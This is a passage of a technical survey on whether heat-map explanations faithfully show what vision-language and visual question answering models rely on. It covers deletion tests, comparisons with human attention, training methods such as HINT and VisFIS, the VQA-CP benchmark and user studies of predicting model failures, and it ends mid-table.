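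Masked pictures are unlike anything in the training data, so a model's confidence may fall just because the picture looks strange. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) therefore relies on small deletions, before this effect dominates. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which tests maps on the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-3B, reports results with 5, 15 and 30 percent of the pixels removed. Masking a random region of the same size is a useful control, because masking any region does some damage.

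Visual question answering poses a further problem because the model may be able to answer from the question alone. Ky and colleagues asked a model "Is there a tennis racket?" and masked the region that people had marked as the racket. The model's confidence hardly changed. If either the picture or the question would be enough on its own for full confidence, a map that marks the right region gets the worst possible deletion score, 1.0, and any map gets a perfect insertion score. Ky and colleagues conclude that the test penalises faithful maps, but a human outline of the racket is faithful only if the model used the evidence there. A flat curve doesn't show whether the model could have answered from either source or ignored the picture.

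Their alternative masks the image and the question separately and together, and measures how far the answer depends on the combination:

synergy = confidence with both masked − confidence with only the image masked − confidence with only the question masked + confidence with neither masked.

In each case, only the highlighted patches and words are masked. If the model needs both, the result is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If it needs only the words, masking the patches has no effect, and the result is 0 − 1 − 0 + 1 = 0. If either is enough alone, the result is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. The full measure averages this quantity over many mask sizes and combines it with an insertion version.

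### When methods disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same output. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 percent of the data scientists said they encountered such conflicts in their daily work. The researchers call for principled measures to show which explanation is reliable when two conflict.

Some heat maps conflict because their methods measure different things. Suppose a model is shown a photograph of two buses and asked, "Is there a bus?" Occlusion greys out one patch at a time and records how much the model's score for its answer drops. Its map would be nearly blank, because hiding either bus leaves the other visible. A method that shows the model one part of the picture at a time would highlight both buses, since each is enough for a "yes". Both maps describe the model correctly, but a viewer who saw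 only the nearly blank one might think the model had guessed.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with an adjustable level of agreement. This removes conflicts that would puzzle a user, but it doesn't make the explanations more faithful, because two methods can agree on the same wrong features.

### Comparing maps with where people look

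When nobody knows which map is right, one option is to compare the model's map with a map of human attention. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) collected data for this comparison in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a blurred photograph with a question. The workers gradually sharpened the parts they needed by rubbing the mouse over them, and those parts formed the person's attention map.

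Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task, and had other people answer the questions from the partly sharpened pictures. These people were right 75.2 percent of the time when the worker who sharpened the picture had not known the answer, and 78.7 percent when the worker had. Workers who didn't know the answer sometimes stopped too early, for example after finding two of three players. In the third version, workers saw both the answer and the sharp original, and accuracy fell to 71.2 percent, perhaps because these workers found it hard to imagine what someone else would need. When the whole photograph was sharp, people answered correctly 80.0 percent of the time. The researchers chose the second version, in which workers saw the answer and the blurred picture. About 800 workers produced maps for 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions.

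To compare two maps, the researchers shrank both to 14 by 14 cells, ranked the cells by weight and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They repeated the comparison after removing the human maps that correlated positively with a blob in the centre of the picture.

| Compared with human maps | All questions | Centred human maps removed |
|---|---|---|
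| Yang and colleagues' stacked attention network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Hierarchical co-attention network, question level | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| General predictor of where people look in a photograph | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.458 | |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | |

On all questions, the central blob resembled human attention far more than either network's map did, although it has no connection with any model or question. Resemblance to human attention is therefore no evidence that a map is faithful to the model, and a lack of it doesn't prove that the map is unfaithful. For example, the stacked attention network multiplies the region vectors by the attention weights, so its map shows a step of the computation whether or not it looks sensible.

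Comparing a model's maps with the human maps Das and colleagues gathered also calls for caution because the workers knew the right answer, so their maps mark the evidence for it. A model that answers wrongly may have used something else, and a map that faithfully showed this would score badly against the human one. The dataset has other uses, including training models to attend where people do.

Deletion tests can score human maps and model maps on the same scale. *GLIMPSE* (2025) ran such a test on a vision-language model, where a lower score is better. With up to 15 percent of the patches masked, human attention maps scored 0.707 and the model's raw attention scored 0.813. The model's answers therefore depended more on the places where people looked than on those its own attention weights marked.

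### Locating disease in chest X-rays

Radiologists provide a stricter standard, because they can outline a finding on an X-ray. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared heat-maps with radiologists on this task. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*, a trade-press article on the study, that the team tested seven methods on ten common pathologies and that all seven consistently did worse than the radiologists. Ridley quotes the team's conclusion that the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

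Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the human benchmark on findings that were small or had complex shapes. The coarse grid behind a Grad-CAM map is a likely reason, since one cell can be larger than a small lesion. Like the comparison with Das and colleagues' maps, this benchmark measures whether a heat-map falls where an expert expects it to. As in Weller's beagle example, a miss may come from the network or from the heat-map method. Either is a problem for a clinician who wants to confirm a finding.

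Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the network was more confident. The quality of a map is therefore some indication of how reliable the output is, but a confidence score would give clinicians much of the same information directly. Experiments with people are needed to learn how clinicians decide when they have such maps.

### Maps from current vision-language models

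Adebayo, Das, Saporta and their colleagues all worked with older networks. *AnswerMap* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of common map types for today's vision-language models (VLMs), and also introduces a new method. The method cuts the image into horizontal and vertical strips and runs the model on each strip alone, with a yes-or-no question about whether the strip contains the target. Each map cell's value is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column.

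The researchers took questions that Qwen3-VL-4B answered correctly, masked the eighth of the picture with the highest values on each map, and counted how often the answer changed. TextVQA questions require the model to read text in the picture, while GQA questions are about objects and their relations.

| Map used to choose the masked region | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|
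| Strip method | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best single layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, combined across layers ("rollout") | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random region | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Plain attention from the best layer did about twice as well as chance on TextVQA and no better than chance on GQA. Occlusion has an advantage in this test because it works in almost the same way as the test. The researchers are also promoting their own method, but that gives them no obvious reason to favour gradient-weighted attention over plain attention, and the gap between the two is wide.

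They also asked the model to point at an object and checked whether the map was high at that point. Attention in Qwen3-VL-4B ranked the correct cell above a random cell only 38 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance, compared with 63.4 percent in the larger Qwen3-VL-8B. A finding about attention maps in one vision-language model may not hold for another size of the same model.

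One cause of the poor results is the attention sink, a patch that receives a large share of the attention but contains nothing relevant. *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of hard-to-read text, found two or three such patches per image in Qwen3-VL. Together they received 41 percent of the attention in the 4B model and 32 percent in the 8B model. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) found a consistent bias towards the image border. An overlay that shows the attention weights directly will be brightest on irrelevant patches.

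Ky and colleagues reach a more favourable view of attention. They applied their synergy measure to eight methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL-3.5-2B. Random maps averaged 0.073 and Grad-CAM 0.084. Attention rollout scored 0.101, just below the best method, AttnLRP (0.102), which traces relevance back through the attention layers. Two methods designed for VLMs scored 0.081. Ky and colleagues suspect that these two work like object detectors and mark what a person expects to see instead of the parts of the image that the model combined with the question.

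Rollout is thus near the top in one comparison and barely above random in the other. The two comparisons used different models, and Ky and colleagues score the ranking of the question's words together with the ranking of the image patches, so a method could score well with a mediocre heat-map. The best method in their comparison beat random maps by only about 0.03, while the scores of individual cases typically varied by 0.10 or more around the average, so even its advantage over chance would be hard to rely on for a single picture. Image-only tests don't settle the matter either, because Ky and colleagues found that masking the image and masking the text gave practically unrelated rankings of the methods (rank correlation −0.06).

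Ky and colleagues found Grad-CAM only slightly better than random, and *AnswerMap* cites a 2024 test by Wu and colleagues on transformer-based image classifiers in which it also scored low. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test on a convolutional network in 2018, but that result is weak evidence of how it performs on a VLM.

Training can make attention more faithful. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a vision-language model with a component that picks out relevant regions. Masking the regions it attended to most cut accuracy on a visual search benchmark from 83.8 to 36.5 percent, while masking the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7 percent. *NAS-PO* (2026) compared how often answers changed after removing the most-attended 15 percent of patches and after removing the least-attended 15 percent. The two rates differed by 13 percentage points with an ordinary reinforcement-learning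 method and by 31 with one that also trains the model's attention.

For an ordinary open-weight VLM in 2026, a plain attention map is a poor guide to what the answer depended on, and weighting the attention by gradients seems to help. Maps made by altering the picture do best in deletion tests, but each map requires running the model many times. They are also the only kind that outsiders can make for closed models, whose weights and gradients they can't see. *AnswerMap* produced maps for GPT-6-sol this way but tested faithfulness only on open models with up to 30 billion parameters.

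### Faithful maps of wrong answers

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* reports that masking the 30 percent of image patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma, so both models needed what was in those patches. Yet across 3,090 questions, whether the answer was right had almost no correlation with the number of separate clusters in the attention map (0.001) or the spread of the attention (−0.012). A classifier trained on 11 features of the attention, with the correct answers available during training, distinguished right from wrong answers with 52 to 55 percent accuracy.

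The attention weights contain some information about correctness. A more elaborate classifier that used all 32 layers of one model could rank a right answer above a wrong one 72.5 percent of the time. No user could do this by eye from a single overlay. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activations reached 95.6 percent on the same task. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same data, reports that when a model gave the same answer ten times out of ten, it was right in 90.8 percent of cases.

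The strip method is a partial exception. *AnswerMap* tests it on questions about whether an object is present. Qwen3-VL-4B answered "yes" 4,006 times, and 223 of those answers were wrong. When a right "yes" was paired with a wrong one, the map's peak was higher for the right one in about 83 percent of pairs. This is useful, but it is close to a confidence score, since the values in the map are the model's own probabilities of "yes" for parts of the picture. An overlay that gives the strongest colour to the highest value in each picture would also hide the difference.

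Users get no such warning from the location of the highlighted region. Masking that region changed 41.0 percent of the right "yes" answers and 69.5 percent of the wrong ones. Masking a random region changed 1.4 and 11.2 percent, respectively. By this test, the maps for absent objects were at least as faithful as the maps for present ones. As in the truck case, a map can be faithful and still give the user no reason to doubt a wrong answer.

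## Training experiments: whether heat-maps make question-answering models better

Heat-maps that don't help users spot wrong answers could still help researchers build models that give fewer of them. Researchers have tried training VQA models to make their heat-maps match the regions that people marked as relevant. More recently, they have had a model zoom in on the part of the picture that its own attention map highlights.

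If a model's answers get better, the heat-map may have improved the model because the training or the zooming depended on which regions the map marked. Alternatively, someone may have used the map to find a fault and then repaired it. The map may also only accompany the answers, without affecting how many are right. To tell whether the map itself improved the model, experimenters have to change the marked regions and keep everything else the same.

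### VQA-CP: changing the usual answers

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) introduced VQA-CP, a benchmark that penalises VQA models for answering from the wording of the questions. "CP" stands for "changing priors", because the usual answer to a type of question changes between training and test.

They pooled the training and validation questions of the VQA dataset and grouped those with the same opening words and the same answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" are in the same group if both answers are "white", while a question about a black dog is in another. Each group went entirely to training or entirely to test. In one version, "tennis" is the most common training answer to questions beginning "What sport", but "skiing" is the most common test answer, so a model that has learned to reply "tennis" regardless of the photograph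 can't answer the skiing questions correctly. A model that recognises skiing still can, since the test questions use mostly familiar words. In the second version, 99 percent of their content words also occur in the training questions.

Every model tested did much worse on the new arrangement. The stacked attention network of Yang and colleagues scored 52.0 percent overall on VQA v2, a later edition of the original dataset, and 25.0 percent on VQA-CP v2, which uses the same questions in the new arrangement. A model that received only the question fell from 43.0 to 16.0 percent. On yes/no questions, the stacked attention network fell from 68.9 to 38.4 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

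### HINT: ranking regions as people do

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, reasoned that a model would rely less on the question's wording if it relied on the same parts of the picture as people do. They started from UpDn, a standard VQA model of the time. An object detector finds objects and other salient regions in the photograph and describes each with a list of numbers. The model then weights the regions by their relevance to the question. After ordinary training, they trained the model further with an additional loss (a loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce). They called the method HINT, for Human Importance-aware Network Tuning. The human maps came from Das and colleagues' dataset and covered about 6 percent of the questions.

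The method first gives each region k a human importance score:

s(k) = E_in(k) / (E_in(k) + E_out(k)),

where E_in is the average human attention inside the region's box and E_out the average outside it. A region with 0.6 inside and 0.2 outside scores 0.75. The network's own importance for the region is a gradient, much like the weights in Grad-CAM:

α(k) = Σ ∂y / ∂P(k, i), with the sum over all numbers i in the region's description P(k),

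where y is the score of the right answer. Selvaraju and colleagues used the right answer even when the model preferred another, because it is hard to say what the correct evidence for a wrong answer would be.

The two kinds of score have different scales, so HINT compares only their order. It goes through all pairs of regions and finds those that the network ranks the opposite way from people:

L = Σ |α(r′) − α(r)| + λ · (ordinary VQA loss), with the sum over all misordered pairs.

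Suppose the question is "Did he hit the ball?" and the human scores are 0.8 for the bat, 0.5 for the player and 0.3 for the crowd, while the network's are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Only the bat and the player are in the wrong order, so the sum is 0.4. Training then raises the bat's importance or lowers the player's. Meanwhile, the ordinary loss keeps the model answering questions.

HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 39.5 to 46.7 percent, and on VQA v2 from 62.9 to 63.4 percent. On VQA-CP, accuracy rose by 22 points on yes/no questions but by only 3 on questions with open answers, and it fell slightly on questions about numbers. When the researchers applied the same ranking loss directly to the model's attention weights, VQA-CP accuracy barely changed, at 39.4 percent. They explained that later layers do not have to use what the attention selects. When they masked regions one at a time,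 the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

Selvaraju and colleagues also claim that HINT makes models more trustworthy. Their main evidence comes from photo-captioning models. Forty-two online workers compared heat-maps from an ordinary model and a HINT-trained one and rated which model seemed more reasonable. They preferred the HINT-trained model in 49.9 percent of cases and the ordinary one in 33.1 percent. Both maps explained the same correct caption, so the study measured plausibility. It can't show whether the workers would have accepted right captions and rejected wrong ones.

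### Self-critical reasoning: penalising wrong answers that use the right evidence

HINT doesn't address wrong answers whose maps already lie in the right place, as in the truck case. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) reports many of these. For example, a model was shown a man with a banana and asked "What is the man eating?" It relied on the banana but answered "hot dog", a more common answer in training. Moving the map for "banana" onto the banana would not help, because the map was already there.

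Their method starts with a set of six detected objects that are likely to matter. S(a, k) is the sensitivity of answer a to object k, meaning the sum of the gradients of a's probability with respect to the numbers that describe k. The first loss is

L₁ = min over k in the set of Σ max(0, S(right answer, j) − S(right answer, k)), where the sum is over all objects j outside the set.

For each object in the set, one adds up the amounts by which outside objects exceed it, and the lowest total counts. The loss is zero once some object in the set matters at least as much to the right answer as every object outside it. The object with the lowest total is k*, here the banana. The second loss looks at up to five wrong answers that the model ranks above the right one:

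L₂ = Σ w(a) · (S(a, k*) − S(right answer, k*)), with the sum over these wrong answers a.

Reducing L₂ makes the banana count less towards "hot dog" and more towards "banana". The weight w(a) is small for answers close in meaning to the correct one, such as "cattle" when the correct answer is "cow". Training adds both losses to the ordinary VQA loss.

Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose from 39.7 to 49.2 percent with sets taken from the human attention maps, and to 49.5 percent with sets built from the objects that people named in written explanations. On VQA v2, it fell from 63.5 to 62.2 percent in both cases. A wrong prediction was more sensitive to the key object than the right answer was on about 20 percent of test questions, down from 35.5 percent. Wu and Mooney also built sets from only the nouns in the question and answer, with no extra human input, and accuracy on VQA-CP v2 still reached 48.5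 percent. These sets contained more than half of the objects in the human ones, but the result suggested that careful human marking added little.

### The same gain from random regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the gains depended on the regions people had marked. They trained both methods with the human scores, then with each score s replaced by 1 − s, so that the least relevant regions ranked highest. They also used random scores, drawn either once or again in every pass through the data. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over five runs.

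| Additional training of UpDn | VQA-CP v2, training questions | VQA-CP v2, test questions | VQA v2, validation questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, relevant regions | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random regions | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| HINT, changing random regions | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| Self-critical, relevant regions | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
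| Self-critical, irrelevant regions | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| Self-critical, fixed random regions | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Self-critical, changing random regions | 69.6 | 49.2 | 61.5 |
| Zero targets on 1% of the data | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

Within each method, the choice of regions changed the VQA-CP test score by at most 0.2 points, and the differences were not statistically significant. Models trained on relevant regions and models trained on random regions were both right or both wrong on about 90 percent of the test questions.

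Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, which means anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. All versions lost accuracy on the training questions. In VQA-CP v2, "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test, so a model that answers "no" less often scores better even if it makes no better use of the picture. The gains were concentrated on yes/no questions, where HINT's accuracy rose from 41.1 to 65.2 percent with relevant regions and to 67.2 percent with irrelevant ones. Accuracy on number questions, many of which require finding and counting objects, stayed between 11 and 14 percent for every version.

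The last row of the table tests this explanation directly. The researchers dropped the regions altogether and added a loss that pushes the score of every possible answer towards zero, including the right one:

L = loss against the right answers + λ · loss against zero for every answer.

This can't teach a model where the evidence is. Applied to a fixed 1 percent of the training data, it still produced 48.9 percent.

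On questions with open answers, training on relevant regions hardly helped. The self-critical method scored 48.0 percent with them, while UpDn scored 47.2 without any additional training and 47.8 with the zero targets. The method scored 45.1 with random regions, so the gap between relevant and random regions comes mostly from the harm that random regions did. The yes/no questions hide this gap in the total.

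Training with HINT improved the maps somewhat. On VQA-CP, the rank correlation between the model's importance scores and the human ones was 0.01 for UpDn, about 0.05 after HINT with random regions, and 0.10 after HINT with relevant regions. But the better maps did not make the answers more accurate, since equally many answers were right without them. Even with relevant regions, only 30 percent of HINT's right answers depended most on one of the three regions that people considered most relevant.

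Shrestha and colleagues found a loss of accuracy on VQA v2, whereas the original HINT experiment found a small gain. They also saw small gains when they continued training on all the questions. Accuracy fell when they used only the questions with human markings, as they and others had done for VQA-CP.

### How far a guess gets on VQA-CP

The three researchers and others then examined the benchmark in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020). They pointed out that the answer frequencies in the VQA-CP test are roughly the inverse of those in training. They wrote a program that uses only the opening words of the question, not the picture, and picks answers at random, favoring those that were rare in training. It got 83.3 percent of the yes/no questions right, more than any published method they listed, and 49.3 percent of the number questions. On questions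 with the same answer frequencies as the training data, its yes/no accuracy was 55.4 percent.

Many researchers had also used the test questions to choose their settings, because VQA-CP has no separate validation set. This favours any method that happens to invert the usual answers. Teney and colleagues recommend reporting results on questions with open answers separately, since guessing gets almost none of them right. They also recommend testing the same trained model on questions whose answer frequencies match those in training.

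They raise another possible reason for the gains from human maps. The questions that have these maps are a biased sample, with answer frequencies closer to those of the test set. Additional training on these questions might help no matter which regions are marked, which would also fit the random-region result. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the zero-target loss did about as well on small random samples of the training data.

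### Replies: better objectives and cleaner labels

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) accepted the criticism of HINT and the self-critical method but argued that human regions can help if used differently. Their method trains a model to answer correctly from the relevant objects alone, to have low confidence when given only irrelevant ones, to give irrelevant objects little importance, and to match its heat-map to the human one. They tested it on CLEVR-XAI (computer-drawn scenes with exact outlines of the relevant objects), GQA (photographs with labelled objects), and the questions with human attention maps. The table shows UpDn's accuracy, in percent, on test questions with changed answer frequencies.

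| Training | Drawn scenes | GQA | Human-attention questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| HINT's approach | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| Wu and Mooney's approach | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS with random regions | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VisFIS did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets when it was given random regions, so its gain depends on the regions. With the real regions, it also raised accuracy on questions whose answer frequencies hadn't changed, from 71.4 to 72.8 percent in the drawn scenes. That gain would be unexpected if VisFIS had only weakened the model's tendency to give the usual answer. The shift in answers was milder than in VQA-CP, with 80 percent of each question type on one side and 20 on the other, so inverting the usual answer would raise accuracy less. The older approaches showed no clear benefit under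 these conditions.

Matching the model's heat-maps to human ones accounts for part of the VisFIS gain. In the drawn scenes, it added 4.8 points when used alone, compared with 7.0 for all the objectives together. But the complete VisFIS model's maps resembled the human ones less than the ordinary model's did (22.7 versus 28.8), so someone who judged the two models by the plausibility of their maps would have preferred the one that answered worse.

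Ying and colleagues also analysed four million individual predictions on the drawn scenes, and tested whether each map was faithful by keeping or removing the highlighted objects. When the map was faithful, answers with the most human-like maps had about a 90 percent chance of being right, compared with about 12.5 percent for those with the least human-like maps. When the map was unfaithful, its resemblance to the human map hardly predicted whether the answer was right. The argument for showing maps to users depends on maps differing between right and wrong answers, and these results support the idea that they can. But a user would have to know where the evidence for the right answer lies and which maps are faithful. The researchers got both from annotations and computations that users don't have.

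The gain was also much smaller with LXMERT, a stronger transformer model pretrained on pictures and text. VisFIS raised its accuracy on the drawn scenes with changed frequencies from 73.8 to 74.8 percent.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, suspected that poor data had hidden a real benefit. These models use regions found by an object detector, which often misses or misidentifies the relevant object. If the detector mistakes a cow for something else, the training pushes the model to rely on a region that lacks the information "cow". In the GQA dataset, only 30 percent of the training questions came with all the information needed to answer them. Matching regions by location alone marked 5.4 objects per question as relevant, and checking their content reduced this to 2.6.

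The researchers described each object by its name, attributes and position so they could check what the model received. For the corrected training, they added missing objects and fixed wrong labels. They tested on questions for which the detector had found everything relevant, and they didn't alter the detector's output for the test inputs. For questions with changed answer frequencies, the table shows how many percentage points each method gained over training on the same data without it.

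| Method | Usual training data | Corrected training data |
|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | +1.7 | +6.3 |
| Matching attention weights to human regions | −0.7 | +3.6 |
| Self-critical reasoning | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| HINT | −1.1 | +1.6 |

Matching the attention weights, which had failed in the HINT experiments, now had the second-largest effect. Reich and Schultz report no random-region control, so some of these gains could still come from regularisation. Their comparison of two ways to mark the relevant objects in the corrected data partly makes up for this. VisFIS reached 66.4 percent when they marked objects by location alone and 68.8 percent when they also checked the content. If the gains came only from regularisation, more accurate marks wouldn't be expected to raise the score.

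The benefit is real but limited to some methods and questions. With LXMERT and corrected data, VisFIS gained 2.8 points and the self-critical method gained 0.1, while HINT lost 2.2. On the questions with human attention maps, the corrections brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because these questions refer less explicitly to objects and the object labels are sparse. Correcting the data also requires knowing the true objects in every training picture, and Reich and Schultz offer the correction as a tool for analysis. Supplying the missing information raised UpDn's accuracy from 55.9 to 62.5 percent without any training on heat-maps, a larger gain than any heat-map method added on top of it.

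### Did the maps reveal the faults?

Heat-maps helped reveal the problems these methods were meant to fix. Selvaraju and colleagues cite maps that highlight a produce stand instead of the bananas in the question. Wu and Mooney found the hot dog problem by comparing the regions behind a wrong answer and a right one. In both cases developers saw something odd and designed a remedy, but given the random-region control, the higher scores don't confirm their diagnosis.

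The more successful diagnoses came from other evidence. Agrawal and colleagues exposed the reliance on wording by changing the answer frequencies and measuring accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues used random regions and training accuracy to find out why the remedies worked. Reich and Schultz found the missing objects by comparing the detector's output with the annotations.

Shrestha and colleagues also warn that hand-picking heat-maps invites confirmation bias, because one can find examples for almost any conclusion. Models trained on irrelevant and random regions correctly answered "surfing" when asked "What is the swimmer doing?", even though the image regions that most influenced their answers did not include the swimmer. A developer who saw only this case might conclude that these models ignore pictures, but might conclude the opposite from a map that highlighted the relevant region.

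### Training with written explanations

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, collected people's written explanations of why an answer is right in a dataset called VQA-X. They trained a model to justify its answers with a sentence and an attention map showing the evidence. They report that training on the written explanations improved the maps, and that the sentences were better when the model also learned to point to the evidence.

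Both improvements concern the explanation. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) describes the model as generating the map from the answer, the question and the image, so the answer comes first. *Attentive Explanations* (2016), an earlier version of the work, notes that a model need not attend to the same evidence when it makes a decision and when it justifies it. A map made this way can become better at locating the evidence while the answers stay the same.

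Wu and Mooney's best result in the self-critical experiments used written explanations from VQA-X, so the experiments can test whether those explanations improve answers. When Shrestha and colleagues repeated the work, accuracy on VQA-CP was 49.1 percent with the objects named in the explanations and 49.2 percent with irrelevant objects. The content of the explanations made no measurable difference to overall accuracy.

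An explanation that only accompanies an answer may still be informative. Park and colleagues asked people to judge whether the model had answered correctly. People were right 57.5 percent of the time without an explanation, 61.5 percent with explanations from a version of the model without attention, and 70.0 percent with explanations from the full model. The 8.5-point difference between the two versions is not necessarily due to the heat-map, because learning to produce the map had also improved the written explanations.

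### Cropping the picture with the model's own attention

More recent work uses the heat-map while the model is answering, without human-marked regions or further training. Vision-language models often fail on small details, and *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) argues that the main problem is perception rather than localisation, since the models tend to attend to the right place, as Liu and colleagues also found.

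The remedy is to use the model's attention or gradients to find the region, crop the picture to it, and enlarge the crop. Suppose the image encoder divides every picture into a 24 by 24 grid of patches. A road sign that takes up a twentieth of the picture's width and height covers about 1.4 patches. If the crop keeps a quarter of the width and height, the same sign covers about 23 patches, and its lettering may become legible.

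The researchers built three versions of the method, including one based on attention alone and one that weights the attention by gradients. They used a small sample of TextVQA questions to choose which layer to read the attention from. They conclude that cropping can reduce the perception problem and that it adds to the benefits of methods that require training. They also note that cropping does not suit questions that need a view of the whole picture. A crop around one player, for instance, would not help a model count the team.

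*LookWise* (2026) argues against cropping every picture because, on easy questions, the extra detail may be redundant or noisy and can mislead the model into a wrong answer. The researchers compared the model's confidence before and after cropping, and counted a question as needing the crop only if confidence rose. This is a sensible way to decide when to crop, but a model can also become more confident in a wrong answer, so measuring confidence doesn't replace counting right answers.

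Cropping the image to follow the attention map lets the map directly affect the answer, which the maps in Park and colleagues' model cannot do. Researchers can easily adapt the random-region control by cropping to an equally large area chosen at random and counting the right answers again. If accuracy rises only when the crop follows the attention map, the map has improved the model, even if no user or developer looks at it.

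## User experiments: heat-maps and predicting a question-answering system's errors

Several research groups have tested whether heat-maps help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Most used failure prediction, a task in which a person predicts whether a model's answer to a question about a picture will be right. Predicting "right" roughly corresponds to accepting the answer, so one can calculate discrimination if the researchers report results separately for right and wrong answers.

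The match is only rough because participants usually don't see the answer they are judging. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) say they hid the answer to keep the task from being trivial, since anyone can easily check an answer against an everyday photograph. In the truck case, participants would see the photograph, the question and the map, but not the word "pickup", and would have to predict whether the model would answer correctly. A real user has the answer and can judge it together with the map.

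### Fifty examples with feedback

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) report a later version of the same work in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* They recruited 280 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who gave 28,000 responses. The model was the hierarchical co-attention network, whose maps Das and colleagues had compared with human attention. It chooses among 1,000 answers and computes attention weights for both the words of the question and the regions of the picture.

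Each worker judged 100 pictures, all with the same one of seven questions. The questions were about the kind of animal, the time, what the people were doing, whether it was raining, the type of room, the number of people and the colour of the umbrella. During the first 50 pictures, some workers learned after each prediction whether the model had been right, and they could see their running score. The last 50 pictures were a test without feedback. Nobody could take part twice, because returning workers would already have learned about the model.

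Some workers also saw one of three explanations before they made a prediction:

- a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, without the answers themselves
- attention maps over the picture and the question
- a Grad-CAM map for the model's most confident answer

The model answered 58.29 percent of the questions correctly, so a worker who always predicted "right" would have got the same score. Workers without feedback did slightly better, at 62.66 percent. Those who had seen 50 examples with feedback scored 13.09 points higher, or about 75.8 percent. None of the three explanations made a statistically significant difference, whether workers had both feedback and an explanation, saw the explanation only during training, or saw it only in the test and never got feedback.

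In a harder task, other workers had to guess the model's exact answer. The researchers paired the questions with random photographs, so many questions made no sense for the picture. The model still answers such questions. For example, it tends to name a dominant colour such as "blue" when asked about the colour of the grass in a picture without grass. Workers guessed the exact answer 21.27 percent of the time without feedback and 51.11 percent with it. Always guessing the model's most common answer to the question would have been right 31.43 percent of the time. Again, the explanations made no significant difference.

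Feedback works here because the model's answers follow patterns that people can learn. The model usually answers "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the picture shows, and answers "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" instead of a clock time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also informally compared two experts who predicted the model's failures without feedback. A researcher who worked on visual question answering was 80 percent accurate, while a computer vision researcher from another area was 60 percent accurate.

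The workers' comments suggest why the maps did not help. One worker who had seen explanations wrote that "looking at the right spot doesn't always mean she will guess correctly" ("she" is Vicki, the researchers' name for the model). This is the same problem as in the truck case. The researchers also tried the tasks themselves and found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

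The experiment probably overstates the benefit of feedback. Suppose the model identifies the animal correctly in 90 percent of pictures and the number of people in 30 percent. A worker who notices this during training can predict that the model will always be right about animals and always wrong about numbers, and those predictions will be correct 90 percent and 70 percent of the time. Knowing these rates is useful, but it doesn't help the worker find the wrong answers among the animal pictures. The average accuracy doesn't show how much of the 13-point gain came from learning these rates. Users who ask a different question each time would also need more examples to learn them.

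The null result for the heat-maps also has limits, because an experiment of this size can detect a gain as large as the one from feedback but could have missed a gain of two or three points from a heat-map. The 280 workers were divided over seven questions, which leaves 40 per question for both tasks and all combinations of feedback and explanation. If a condition has 14 workers, two for each question, they make 700 test predictions. Two such conditions can easily differ by up to about 4.5 points by chance, and by more if some workers are much better than others.

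### What a classifier finds in the maps

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the model's failures.

| Who or what predicted | Information available | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Question and picture | 62.66% |
| Workers | Question and picture, after 50 examples with feedback | about 75.8% |
| Classifier | Confidence in the top answer | 60% |
| Classifier | Five highest answer probabilities | 61.43% |
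| Classifier | Question and general image features | 65% |
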